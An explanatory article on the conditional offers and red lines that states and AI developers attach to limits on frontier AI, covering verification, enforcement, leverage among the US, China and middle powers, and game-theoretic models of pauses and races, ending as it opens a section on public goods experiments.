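# Conditions that states and AI developers set for cooperating on limits to AI

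## Conditions and refusals in AI negotiations: the basic terms

Researchers, AI company employees and some developers have proposed limits on frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some proposals would ban training runs above a set size. Others call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

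Governments and companies seldom accept limits on AI outright. They say they would accept a limit if their rivals did the same and someone could verify compliance, or that they would reject any agreement containing a particular term.

### Why limits on AI come with conditions

A party that stops AI development while others continue may lose its position without making the world safer. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, gives this reasoning in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Barnett (2026) makes the same argument about states in *The Closing Window*. A state that slows its AI development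 risks falling behind its rivals, so sustained restraint of almost any kind needs international verification, meaning checks that do not depend on the word of the party being inspected.

The two levels reinforce each other. In *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express, 2026), Bharath Reddy of India's Takshashila Institution observes that companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot restrain their companies because of other countries. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each party expects to gain by holding out. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) gives the example of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of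 people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. That may be right, but the laboratories might simply not have wanted to stop, even if they had trusted one another.

The argument applies only when rivals are close behind, since a developer with a long lead can pause for part of that time and still be ahead. It also depends on the rivals being less careful. As Felstead points out, each laboratory may believe this of all the others, but they cannot all be right.

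Developers have not always made their safety commitments conditional on what rivals do. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay development or release until it does. The condition concerns the developer's own model, so the commitment holds whatever rivals do. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a pledge of this type, which the company dropped in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the new policy has one list of measures that Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors, and another that it recommends for the whole industry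 but does not promise to follow alone.

### Offers and refusals

Parties set two kinds of conditions. The first is a conditional offer, such as "we will stop if you verifiably stop", which is called a conditional commitment when the party states it as a promise. The second is a refusal, such as "we will sign nothing that contains X". Here X is a red line, meaning a term or act that the party says in advance it will not accept.

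A party making an offer specifies what the other side must do to get something in return, while a refusal only rules out some deals and leaves the other side to guess which of the rest would be acceptable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a recent example, a draft State Department letter reported by Reuters. Under the draft, a country could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not specify which initiatives would be acceptable, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would ever send it. A government can also reject international cooperation on AI altogether, as President Trump did, according to Reddy, at the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

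In bargaining theory, a party's reservation point is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal, and the bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose two states are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centres. The first would reject any deal with fewer than four inspections, and the second would reject any deal with more than ten, so the bargaining range is four to ten inspections. If the second state then refuses to let inspectors into military sites, and the first would reject any deal without access to those sites, the range is empty, even though neither state has changed the number of inspections it would accept.

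The wording of an offer can hide a refusal. A party that says "We will stop only if you stop" is refusing to stop alone, and strictly it hasn't promised to stop even if the other side does. To offer that, it would have to say "We will stop if you stop."

### The six parts of a condition

A fully specified condition has six parts, and most disputes about conditions turn out to be about one or two of them.

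The first is what the limit covers. Barnett considers a regime that prohibits training runs above a threshold of compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. This limit would leave other inputs unrestricted. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run just under a fixed threshold would, after two years, achieve what had required nine times as much compute when the threshold was set.

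The second part is the trigger, the event that brings the duty into force. It can be a date, the conduct of rivals or, as in an if-then commitment, a capability. The third part is what counts as proof. A party might accept a rival's declaration or insist on inspectors and monitored chips. Some facts cannot yet be proved. According to Barnett, for example, nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model.

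Fourth, someone has to decide whether the trigger has occurred and whether the proof is good enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives that power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China.

The fifth part is what follows a breach. The mildest response is that the other parties may resume the work they had agreed to limit. Sanctions are more severe, and may be imposed through an automatic enforcement trigger, a rule under which a defined breach brings a penalty without a new political decision. The most severe response is unilateral force, meaning sabotage or attack by one state, on its own judgment, to stop another's programme.

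The last part is the exit condition, which sets how the duty ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, separates relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit, from termination conditions, which end the whole agreement. Finke examined the exit terms of several arms control and environmental treaties, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found no criteria for ending the whole treaty in any of them. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave early.

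A party that refuses usually objects to one part of a proposal. For example, a party that says "no inspectors at military sites" is rejecting a form of proof of compliance, and one that says "no automatic penalties" is rejecting a consequence of breach. A party that rejects one form of proof may accept another.

### A worked example

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. If developers had the means to check on one another, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The table divides Anthropic's sentence into the six parts.

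| Part | What the sentence contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Frontier AI development, slowed or paused | Which activities, and how much slower |
| Trigger | Verification systems exist and other frontier developers also slow or pause | Which developers count, and who moves first |
| Proof | The others act "in a verifiable manner" | The method, and how much certainty is enough |
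| Who decides | Nothing | Everything |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Everything |
| How the duty ends | The pause is temporary | What would lift it |

"We expect that we would" is also a forecast of the company's own behaviour, not strictly a conditional commitment. Anthropic acknowledges several of the gaps a few lines later, where it writes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it does not mention penalties there. The natural reading is that if another developer resumed, the condition would fail and Anthropic would be free to resume too, though the company does not spell this out. Anthropic does write that a meaningful pause needs well-resourced laboratories in multiple countries to take part. Since only the United States and China have frontier developers, the offer in practice depends on Chinese participation.

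An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out fuller conditions, including when a commitment applies, what it requires and when it ends. In the first case, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic then promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, delaying if it must. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions are met, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

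Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, which the policy's introduction describes as likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation. The June sentence does not cover it either, because a careless rival is by assumption not slowing down.

### Who holds what leverage

How much a party can gain by setting a condition depends on what it can do if the others refuse. The main parties in AI negotiations all have partial leverage, meaning they can block an outcome or make it harder to achieve, but they cannot impose the one they want.

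The United States is in the strongest position. Finke assumed in July 2026 that its best models were about seven months ahead of China's. Its lead in chips is wider. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. Later Epoch figures, relayed by Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, measure new supply instead of existing stock. They put the US share of AI computing power delivered between 2022 and June 2026 at about 72% and China's at less than 10%, with the US share at 78% in the first half of 2026 alone.

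Washington can therefore slow China down by withholding chips, but each time it does, Beijing has more reason to do without them. Nvidia, the leading US chipmaker, had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to its chief executive (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). By the first half of 2026, its share was 34% and its Chinese rival Huawei's was 28%, according to the research firm IDC (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026). Chinese chips are still weaker on average, but the US lead is not enough to make China sign an agreement.

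China's main leverage is that it can refuse to join limits on AI. By Finke's figure, a US pause of more than seven months would erase the American lead if China continued at its usual pace. This gives Beijing something close to a veto over long American pauses, at least while American leaders care about the lead. China has no similar way to make the United States slow down.

States below the United States and China are often called middle powers. The term is contested; *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies it to advanced economies outside those two countries. Some middle powers are home to essential parts of the chip supply chain. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon; South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix for memory; and Japan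 for ultra-pure materials. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Such a position gives a government less influence than one might expect. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former US and Dutch officials about their 2022–2024 talks on stopping ASML from selling certain machines to China. The Dutch government imposed controls in June 2023, and the interviews suggest it would not have done so then without American pressure. When the US government wanted wider controls that October, it applied its own export law to the Dutch machines. No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. ASML depends on American components, including a light source built in San Diego, so cutting off ASML's deliveries would have hurt the Netherlands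 at least as much as the United States.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what it controls, if a cut-off would harm the leading power more than the middle power, and if the middle power can withstand escalation for long enough. That conclusion rests on a single case, and the Biden administration was unusually keen to stay on good terms with its allies. The Dutch also gained something, since ASML kept shipping under licence for months and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Dylan reads the delay as part of an agreed timetable, but the licences allowed more than Washington had expected, and the Netherlands withdrew some of them in January 2024.

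Middle powers also have votes in international bodies and can choose which ones to join. Both great powers want their signatures. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica and 29 founding members of a rival Chinese-led organisation launched in July 2026.

Developers hold the models and employ the people who build them, and any developer could stop building models tomorrow. But developers are subject to their governments. Brookings recounts that in June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

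Antitrust law may prevent American developers from making a deal with one another. Felstead explains that US law normally treats an agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal regardless of its benefits, and that a joint pause could fall under this rule. The terms that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A US developer therefore has a legal reason to leave parts of an offer unspecified, whatever its intentions. Anthropic's essay does not mention antitrust, so it would be a guess to say that this affected the wording of the June sentence.

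### Kinds of evidence

No two states have yet agreed on a binding limit on frontier AI, so the evidence on how conditions affect such agreements is indirect. Game theory predicts what parties with certain aims and information would do, and other evidence can contradict those predictions. Experiments show how people respond to conditional offers, usually for small sums of money. The history of arms control involves real governments and much higher stakes, but Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Research on verification covers only proof, one of the six parts, and can show which promises a rival could check. Draft agreements show how their drafters would fill in the other parts, but they bind no one. The public record is the most direct source on the parties themselves, but it is also the easiest to misread because a negotiator can gain by exaggerating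 a red line. A party's statements, its actions and analysts' explanations of them therefore have to count as separate evidence.

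## What game theory predicts about conditional offers and refusals

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model of the collective action problem behind AI limits is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by going ahead than by holding back, whatever the other does. A promise to hold back is therefore not worth keeping if the parties deal with each other only once. It can be worth keeping if they deal with each other repeatedly, and simple algebra shows when.

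### When "we will if you will" holds

Suppose two developers choose in every round whether to pause or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Textbooks label these payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to cheat), R = 3 (the reward for joint restraint), P = 1 (the payoff when both race) and S = 0 (the payoff for pausing alone). If the developers play only once, each gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.

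Now suppose they play indefinitely, and each pauses for as long as the other has paused but races forever after a single breach. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value that a party puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff today. It is high when the party is patient and expects the relationship to last. Pausing forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good when

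δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that each developer sees a breach as soon as the round ends. If detection takes n rounds, the cheater collects 5 for n rounds before its payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5, meaning that a developer must value a payoff n rounds away at least half as much as the same payoff today. The minimum δ is therefore 0.5^(1/n), which is about 0.71 for n = 2 and 0.84 for n = 4. If δ is 0.9 and a round is three months, the promise holds with a detection lag of six rounds (18 months) but not seven (21 months).

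Harsher penalties can make up for slow verification. If sanctions push the cheater's payoff after detection from 1 down to −3, the minimum δ for a four-round lag falls from 0.84 to 0.71, the same as for a two-round lag without sanctions. A larger payoff from cheating raises the minimum, to about 0.97 for a four-round lag with T = 20 and no sanctions. If the cheater can win a decisive and permanent advantage before anyone notices, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation, because there are no later rounds in which to punish the cheater.

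*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a continuous-time version of this condition. A state keeps the deal if rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)], where a is the payoff from cheating, z the payoff from keeping the deal, c the cost of having no cooperation, r the rate at which the state discounts the future and Δ the detection lag. The condition must hold for both states. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is therefore harder to enforce than an even one, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

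Fearon also argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously when they expect no deal. They may discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague texts for political purposes, or not negotiate at all.

A deal that passes the test may still not happen. If each developer expects the other to race no matter what, racing is still the best response, so conditional offers make joint restraint possible but do not guarantee it.

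### Pledges among several parties

With more than two parties, the order of their moves matters. Suppose four labs would each pause if enough others did. Lab 1 needs no others, Lab 2 needs one, Lab 3 needs two and Lab 4 needs three. Lab 1 pauses on its own, which meets Lab 2's condition, and then Labs 3 and 4 follow in turn.

If Lab 1 also needs one other lab to pause before it will, the thresholds become 1, 1, 2 and 3. No lab will go first, so all four keep racing, even though each would be content to pause if the other three did. An observer who saw only the outcome might conclude that none of them wanted to pause.

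A simultaneous binding pledge solves this problem. Each lab deposits with a registrar a signed promise to pause if at least its required number of other labs are also bound to pause. The registrar starts with all four labs, removes any whose condition isn't met, and repeats until no more need to be removed. Here the three other labs are enough to meet each lab's condition, so all four pledges take effect at once.

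The result depends on how the labs word their conditions. If Lab 4 refuses to sign, the other three still pause, since none needs more than two others to join. If Lab 3 had also needed three others, Lab 4's refusal would mean that only Labs 1 and 2 would pause. If the other three had all named Lab 4 in their conditions, no lab would pause.

The registrar's rule of looking for the largest group also matters, because the same promises are consistent with nobody pausing. In that case no condition is met, so no lab has broken its promise. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) discuss this difficulty for two players. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to match the other's action, they can keep their commitments either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one commits to match and the other commits to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies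 both commitments.

Their solution is to make each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a "flexible" or a "tough" lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If one spouse hires a flexible lawyer, the other can do no better than to hire one too, so the two sides cooperate even though they play only once.

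Kalai and colleagues prove that, in two-player games, conditional commitments can stabilize any outcome that the players could reach together and that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against a hostile opponent. Each player remains free not to commit at all. They also explain how to extend the result to more players.

The theorem assumes that commitments bind perfectly and that each can depend on the content of the other. Court-enforced contracts come close to this, but no court can force a great power to keep its commitments. Because the theorem allows so many stable outcomes, the players must still agree on one. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, who can promise to disclose it only if the other side's commitment meets a condition. In some of its examples, conditional disclosure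 makes an efficient outcome possible where unconditional disclosure does not.

Conditional pledges can also be cheap talk. Suppose a developer that does not want to pause offers to do so if a particular rival joins. The offer earns it goodwill worth 1, and honouring it would mean a loss of 20. The developer gains by making the offer if the chance of the rival joining is below 5%. A developer that sincerely wants a pause would make the same offer, so anyone who hears it learns almost nothing about whether the developer is sincere.

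Preparing for a pause, for example by building the means for outsiders to check compliance, can separate a sincere developer from an insincere one. If the preparation lowers a developer's payoff by 2, the insincere developer would lose more than the goodwill is worth. A developer that values a pause highly may still find the preparation worthwhile if it makes a pause more likely.

### Tying one's own hands

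A party can also gain by limiting its own choices. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in 1956 and 1960, and Kalai and colleagues trace the study of commitment devices back to him. A negotiator who is free to concede invites pressure to do so. Visibly giving up that freedom, for example by sending an agent with instructions nobody can change, leaves the other side to choose between the offered terms and no deal. A red line can work this way if the other side believes it and hears of it before committing itself. But both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions from which neither can retreat.

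Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games (1988) adds domestic politics. A government negotiates both with foreign governments and with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose consent it needs at home. Putnam calls the agreements that would win this consent the government's win-set. A deal is possible only if the governments' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions, but it also makes an overlap less likely. Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep its promise but cannot get the domestic approval it needs. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a refusal reflects a real domestic constraint or a bargaining tactic.

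### An illustration of the bargaining range

Suppose states A and B agree on a limit for training runs and disagree only about the penalty for a breach, which they score from 0 to 100. A insists on at least 60, because it thinks B would find cheating worthwhile under anything weaker. B accepts at most 40, because it fears being punished for a breach it did not commit. No penalty is acceptable to both states, so the bargaining range is empty.

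The minimum penalty A demands depends on how well inspectors can detect a breach. Suppose that cheating is worth 21 to B and that inspectors would catch it in time with probability 0.35. The penalty must then be at least 21/0.35 = 60 for the expected penalty to match the gain. If faster detection raises the probability to 0.6, the minimum falls to 21/0.6 = 35. The bargaining range now runs from 35 to 40, although B's limit is unchanged and A still insists on a penalty that deters cheating. Two parties that can't agree on penalties may therefore make more progress by negotiating about verification.

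The same example shows why a party might set too strict a red line. Suppose B knows only that A's minimum lies between 30 and 40, with every value equally likely. A penalty of p is worth 40 − p to B, and failing to reach a deal is worth 0. B announces a ceiling that it cannot later change, and A accepts if the ceiling is at or above A's minimum.

| B's ceiling | Chance of a deal | B's gain if there is a deal | B's average gain |
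|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 37 | 70% | 3 | 2.1 |
| 35 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 33 | 30% | 7 | 2.1 |

B does best with a ceiling of 35. The two states then fail to reach a deal half the time, even though there is always a penalty that both would accept.

### Automatic penalties

The example so far assumes that every detected breach leads to a penalty. If a council must vote first and approves only half of the penalties it should, the penalty needed to deter B doubles from 35 to 70. An automatic enforcement trigger removes this uncertainty.

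Automatic penalties also remove doubt about whether anyone will want to punish a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers. If one secretly resumes, the other can restart its own programme, but that would start a dangerous race. It restarts only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk. In Gan's main example the benefit is 1.2 and the cost 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. If racing carried a much higher risk of catastrophe, the leading country would at first prefer to keep waiting, and then no amount of monitoring would deter a breach. Gan does not model automatic penalties, but a penalty that did not depend on the victim's willingness to race would avoid this problem, as long as the parties carried it out.

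But B has to consider false accusations. Suppose one inspection report in ten wrongly finds a breach and the penalty is 35. Under an automatic rule, an innocent B then loses 3.5 per report on average. Under a snapback clause, which restores sanctions unless a vote stops them, B's average loss depends on how often it has enough support to win that vote. It loses only 0.35 per report if it expects to win nine votes out of ten, but the full 3.5 if it expects to lose them all.

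A party that expects to be outvoted therefore has the most reason to fear an automatic rule, at least when it could otherwise block the penalty, for example with a veto. If a majority vote would otherwise decide penalties, the party would lose that vote. It might then prefer an automatic rule that defines a breach precisely, because this gives a hostile majority less discretion.

### Why longer deals are harder to negotiate

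In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience helps cooperation. Fearon argues that patience also makes agreement harder to reach, because states must first choose which deal to enforce, and there are nearly always several that all of them would prefer to no deal.

Fearon's model has two possible deals. State 1 prefers deal x, state 2 prefers deal y, and both prefer either deal to none. Each state holds out, paying the cost of having no agreement, until one of them gives in. The prize for winning this contest is the difference between the deals in every future period, which has a present value of (x − y)/r. The lower the discount rate r, the bigger the prize. Waiting also costs less, since a patient state loses little by getting an agreement tomorrow instead of today. Both states hold out longer as a result. When the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

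(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of having no agreement for each state. In one of Fearon's examples, x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives an expected delay of five years.

The logic also applies to deals with a fixed lifetime. If the gains from cooperating will soon disappear, states have little reason to hold out, and they settle sooner on average. A party that wants quick agreement on AI might therefore propose a short deal, though the parties would then have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

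In Fearon's version with private information, states do not know how much the others would lose from having no deal. States that would lose less hold out longer, so delay reveals a state's strength, which words alone cannot do. A firm refusal backed by months of damaging deadlock therefore gives the other side better evidence of that strength than a refusal announced on the first day.

This result is less secure than the one about detection because Fearon's model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually compromise between them. In models where states can make any offer and know each other's costs, they typically agree at once, however patient they are. When states have private information, some models still produce long delays and others do not.

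### Inspections that reveal secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why parties often do not agree to more inspections, even though inspections would speed up detection. In its model, state A worries that state B will arm in secret. B can let A monitor it, which makes A more likely to detect a breach but may also reveal other information, such as where B's forces are weak or which sites to attack.

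For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter B from arming secretly, which sets a minimum level of openness. The minimum is higher if B could arm faster or if new weapons would give it a larger advantage. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. For example, if deterring B takes a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance reveals too much, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer a limit to an arms race.

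Coe and Vaynman also prove that without this trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Their result differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a large enough temptation prevents any deal, because the states in their model can make monitoring as good as they need. With perfect monitoring, A learns of a breach immediately and is no worse off than without a deal. Until a breach occurs, both states save the cost of arming.

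The trade-off is worse when a restricted activity is small, quick, easy to mistake for civilian work, or carried out near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors can check by visiting a few large plants, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons, which might require them to enter many military bases. A government that already publishes a lot about itself risks less than a secretive one.

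Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, expect great powers to resist intrusive monitoring of AI for similar reasons. Cyber weapons get nearly all their value from secrecy, so "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal", whereas explosives lose nothing when an inspector counts them. They also point out that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out, mainly in regional powers. The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy would ease if inspectors could confirm that a country had kept to a limit without learning what else was on its computers.

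### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth nothing to anyone.

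When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

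Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with full enmity and μ = 2 face zero risk when neither knows any capabilities, a 33% risk when each knows only its own, and a 42% risk when both know each other's as well. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety. This is a possible objection to transparency, but it applies to a race without an agreement. Inspectors who enforce a limit would change what teams can gain by cutting safety, as well as what they know.

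The danger of a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn more about a risky technology over time and decide when to deploy it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind will cut corners to try to win, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose, because states may take more chances with a safer technology.

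Rivals can sometimes end a race by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the weaker competitor gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides have reason to keep the deal. When the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two competitors is neither too small nor too large.

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple, ψ, of its rival's. Under this assumption, a state that pauses alone loses security, so every state reduces safety work to the minimum. But this measure of security leaves out the danger from AI itself. If both states gave up one unit of capability, each would gain ψ and lose 1, so a joint pause would reduce both states' security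 by this measure when ψ is below 1. In that case, neither state would have a reason to accept an offer to pause if the other does, unless it also cared about the danger from AI.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include that danger in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The cost of a catastrophe, C, can exceed the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. They find four kinds of situation. In the first, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. In the second, both race. In the third, the leader pauses while the state behind it races. In the fourth, which they call Trust, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

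In a simplified version of their model, the two states are equal, a racing state always beats a pausing one, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. Racing while the other pauses is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is the better reply to a pause when C exceeds 0.35/0.15, or about 2.3. Below that value the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in the Trust situation, where a one-time offer to pause if the other pauses can succeed without a threat of punishment, provided each believes the other.

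Two governments could therefore react differently to the same offer simply because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity is rising and cite open letters and opinion polls, but these are weak evidence of what the leaders making the decision believe. Their model also leaves out verification.

Verification is central to Gan's model, in which a leader and a follower agree to pause for 36 months but each can secretly resume. More monitoring raises the chance of catching a breach in time, but both countries must pay for it. There must be enough to deter cheating without costing so much that either country would prefer no deal. At the start of Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. A 32% chance of detecting it within that time is enough to deter a rational follower, but if it cheated anyway,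 it would still succeed about two times in three.

The agreement becomes harder to sustain as it goes on. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the deal. The table shows when this happens under different assumptions.

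| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which both countries would still support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supported |

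Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that a follower benefits from overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader for a time, but the leader still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

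More generally, a fixed standard of verification can become inadequate during a pause even if neither side cheats. To address this, an agreement could limit the growth of compute, tighten inspections over time or end sooner.

### Six predictions

1. Conditional offers hold only if the parties see breaches quickly, compared with the time it takes for cheating to pay off.
2. Firm refusals improve a party's terms if there is a deal, but they raise the risk of no deal.
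3. The longer a deal binds, the harder the parties bargain over it.
4. Parties resist inspection that would expose exploitable secrets, even when they favour the limit that the inspectors would check.
5. An offer that depends on an unlikely joiner says little about a party's intentions unless the party backs it with costly action.
6. Automatic penalties deter more than penalties that need a new decision, but parties accept them less readily, above all a party that expects to be outvoted.

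### Limits of the models

Some of the predictions have stronger support than others. Prediction 1 follows from almost any model in which cheating benefits the cheater until someone notices. Prediction 3 depends on states holding out for one of a few possible deals. Prediction 6 is based on a simple calculation of expected penalties, and Gan's analysis of credible responses supports only that prediction's claim about deterrence.

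The models also differ on which drawback of monitoring matters. Coe and Vaynman treat the money spent on monitoring as negligible and the exposure of secrets as the main obstacle, while Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm to security. An AI agreement could face both problems, which would make it harder to reach than either model implies.

Most of the models treat a state as a single decision-maker that knows what it wants and calculates correctly. Real governments contain agencies with different aims, and leaders may misjudge how close a rival is or care about matters that no payoff table includes. Many of the models also reduce a long list of possible limits to a choice between pausing and racing. The models can show which way faster detection or a harsher penalty should push the parties, but not how strongly.

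Testing the predictions against real negotiations raises another problem. Fearon observes that states seldom begin serious talks if they expect enforcement to fail, so most of the talks that historians can study are ones in which the parties thought they could solve the enforcement problem. A record with few disputes over cheating is therefore weak evidence against prediction 1.

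## What experiments and surveys show about conditional cooperation

Laboratory researchers decide who plays and under what rules, so their results are not limited to cases in which the parties already expected a deal to work. Most experiments on conditional cooperation use the public goods game, which poses the same problem as the prisoner's dilemma, but for a larger group whose members can usually choose how much to give.

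### The public goods game

In a common version of the public goods game, each of four players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who gave nothing. A token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

If nobody gives anything, each player ends with 20 tokens. If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and a player who gives everything while the others give nothing gets 8. Players who care only about their own earnings will therefore give nothing, just as developers in the earlier example race when they meet only once.

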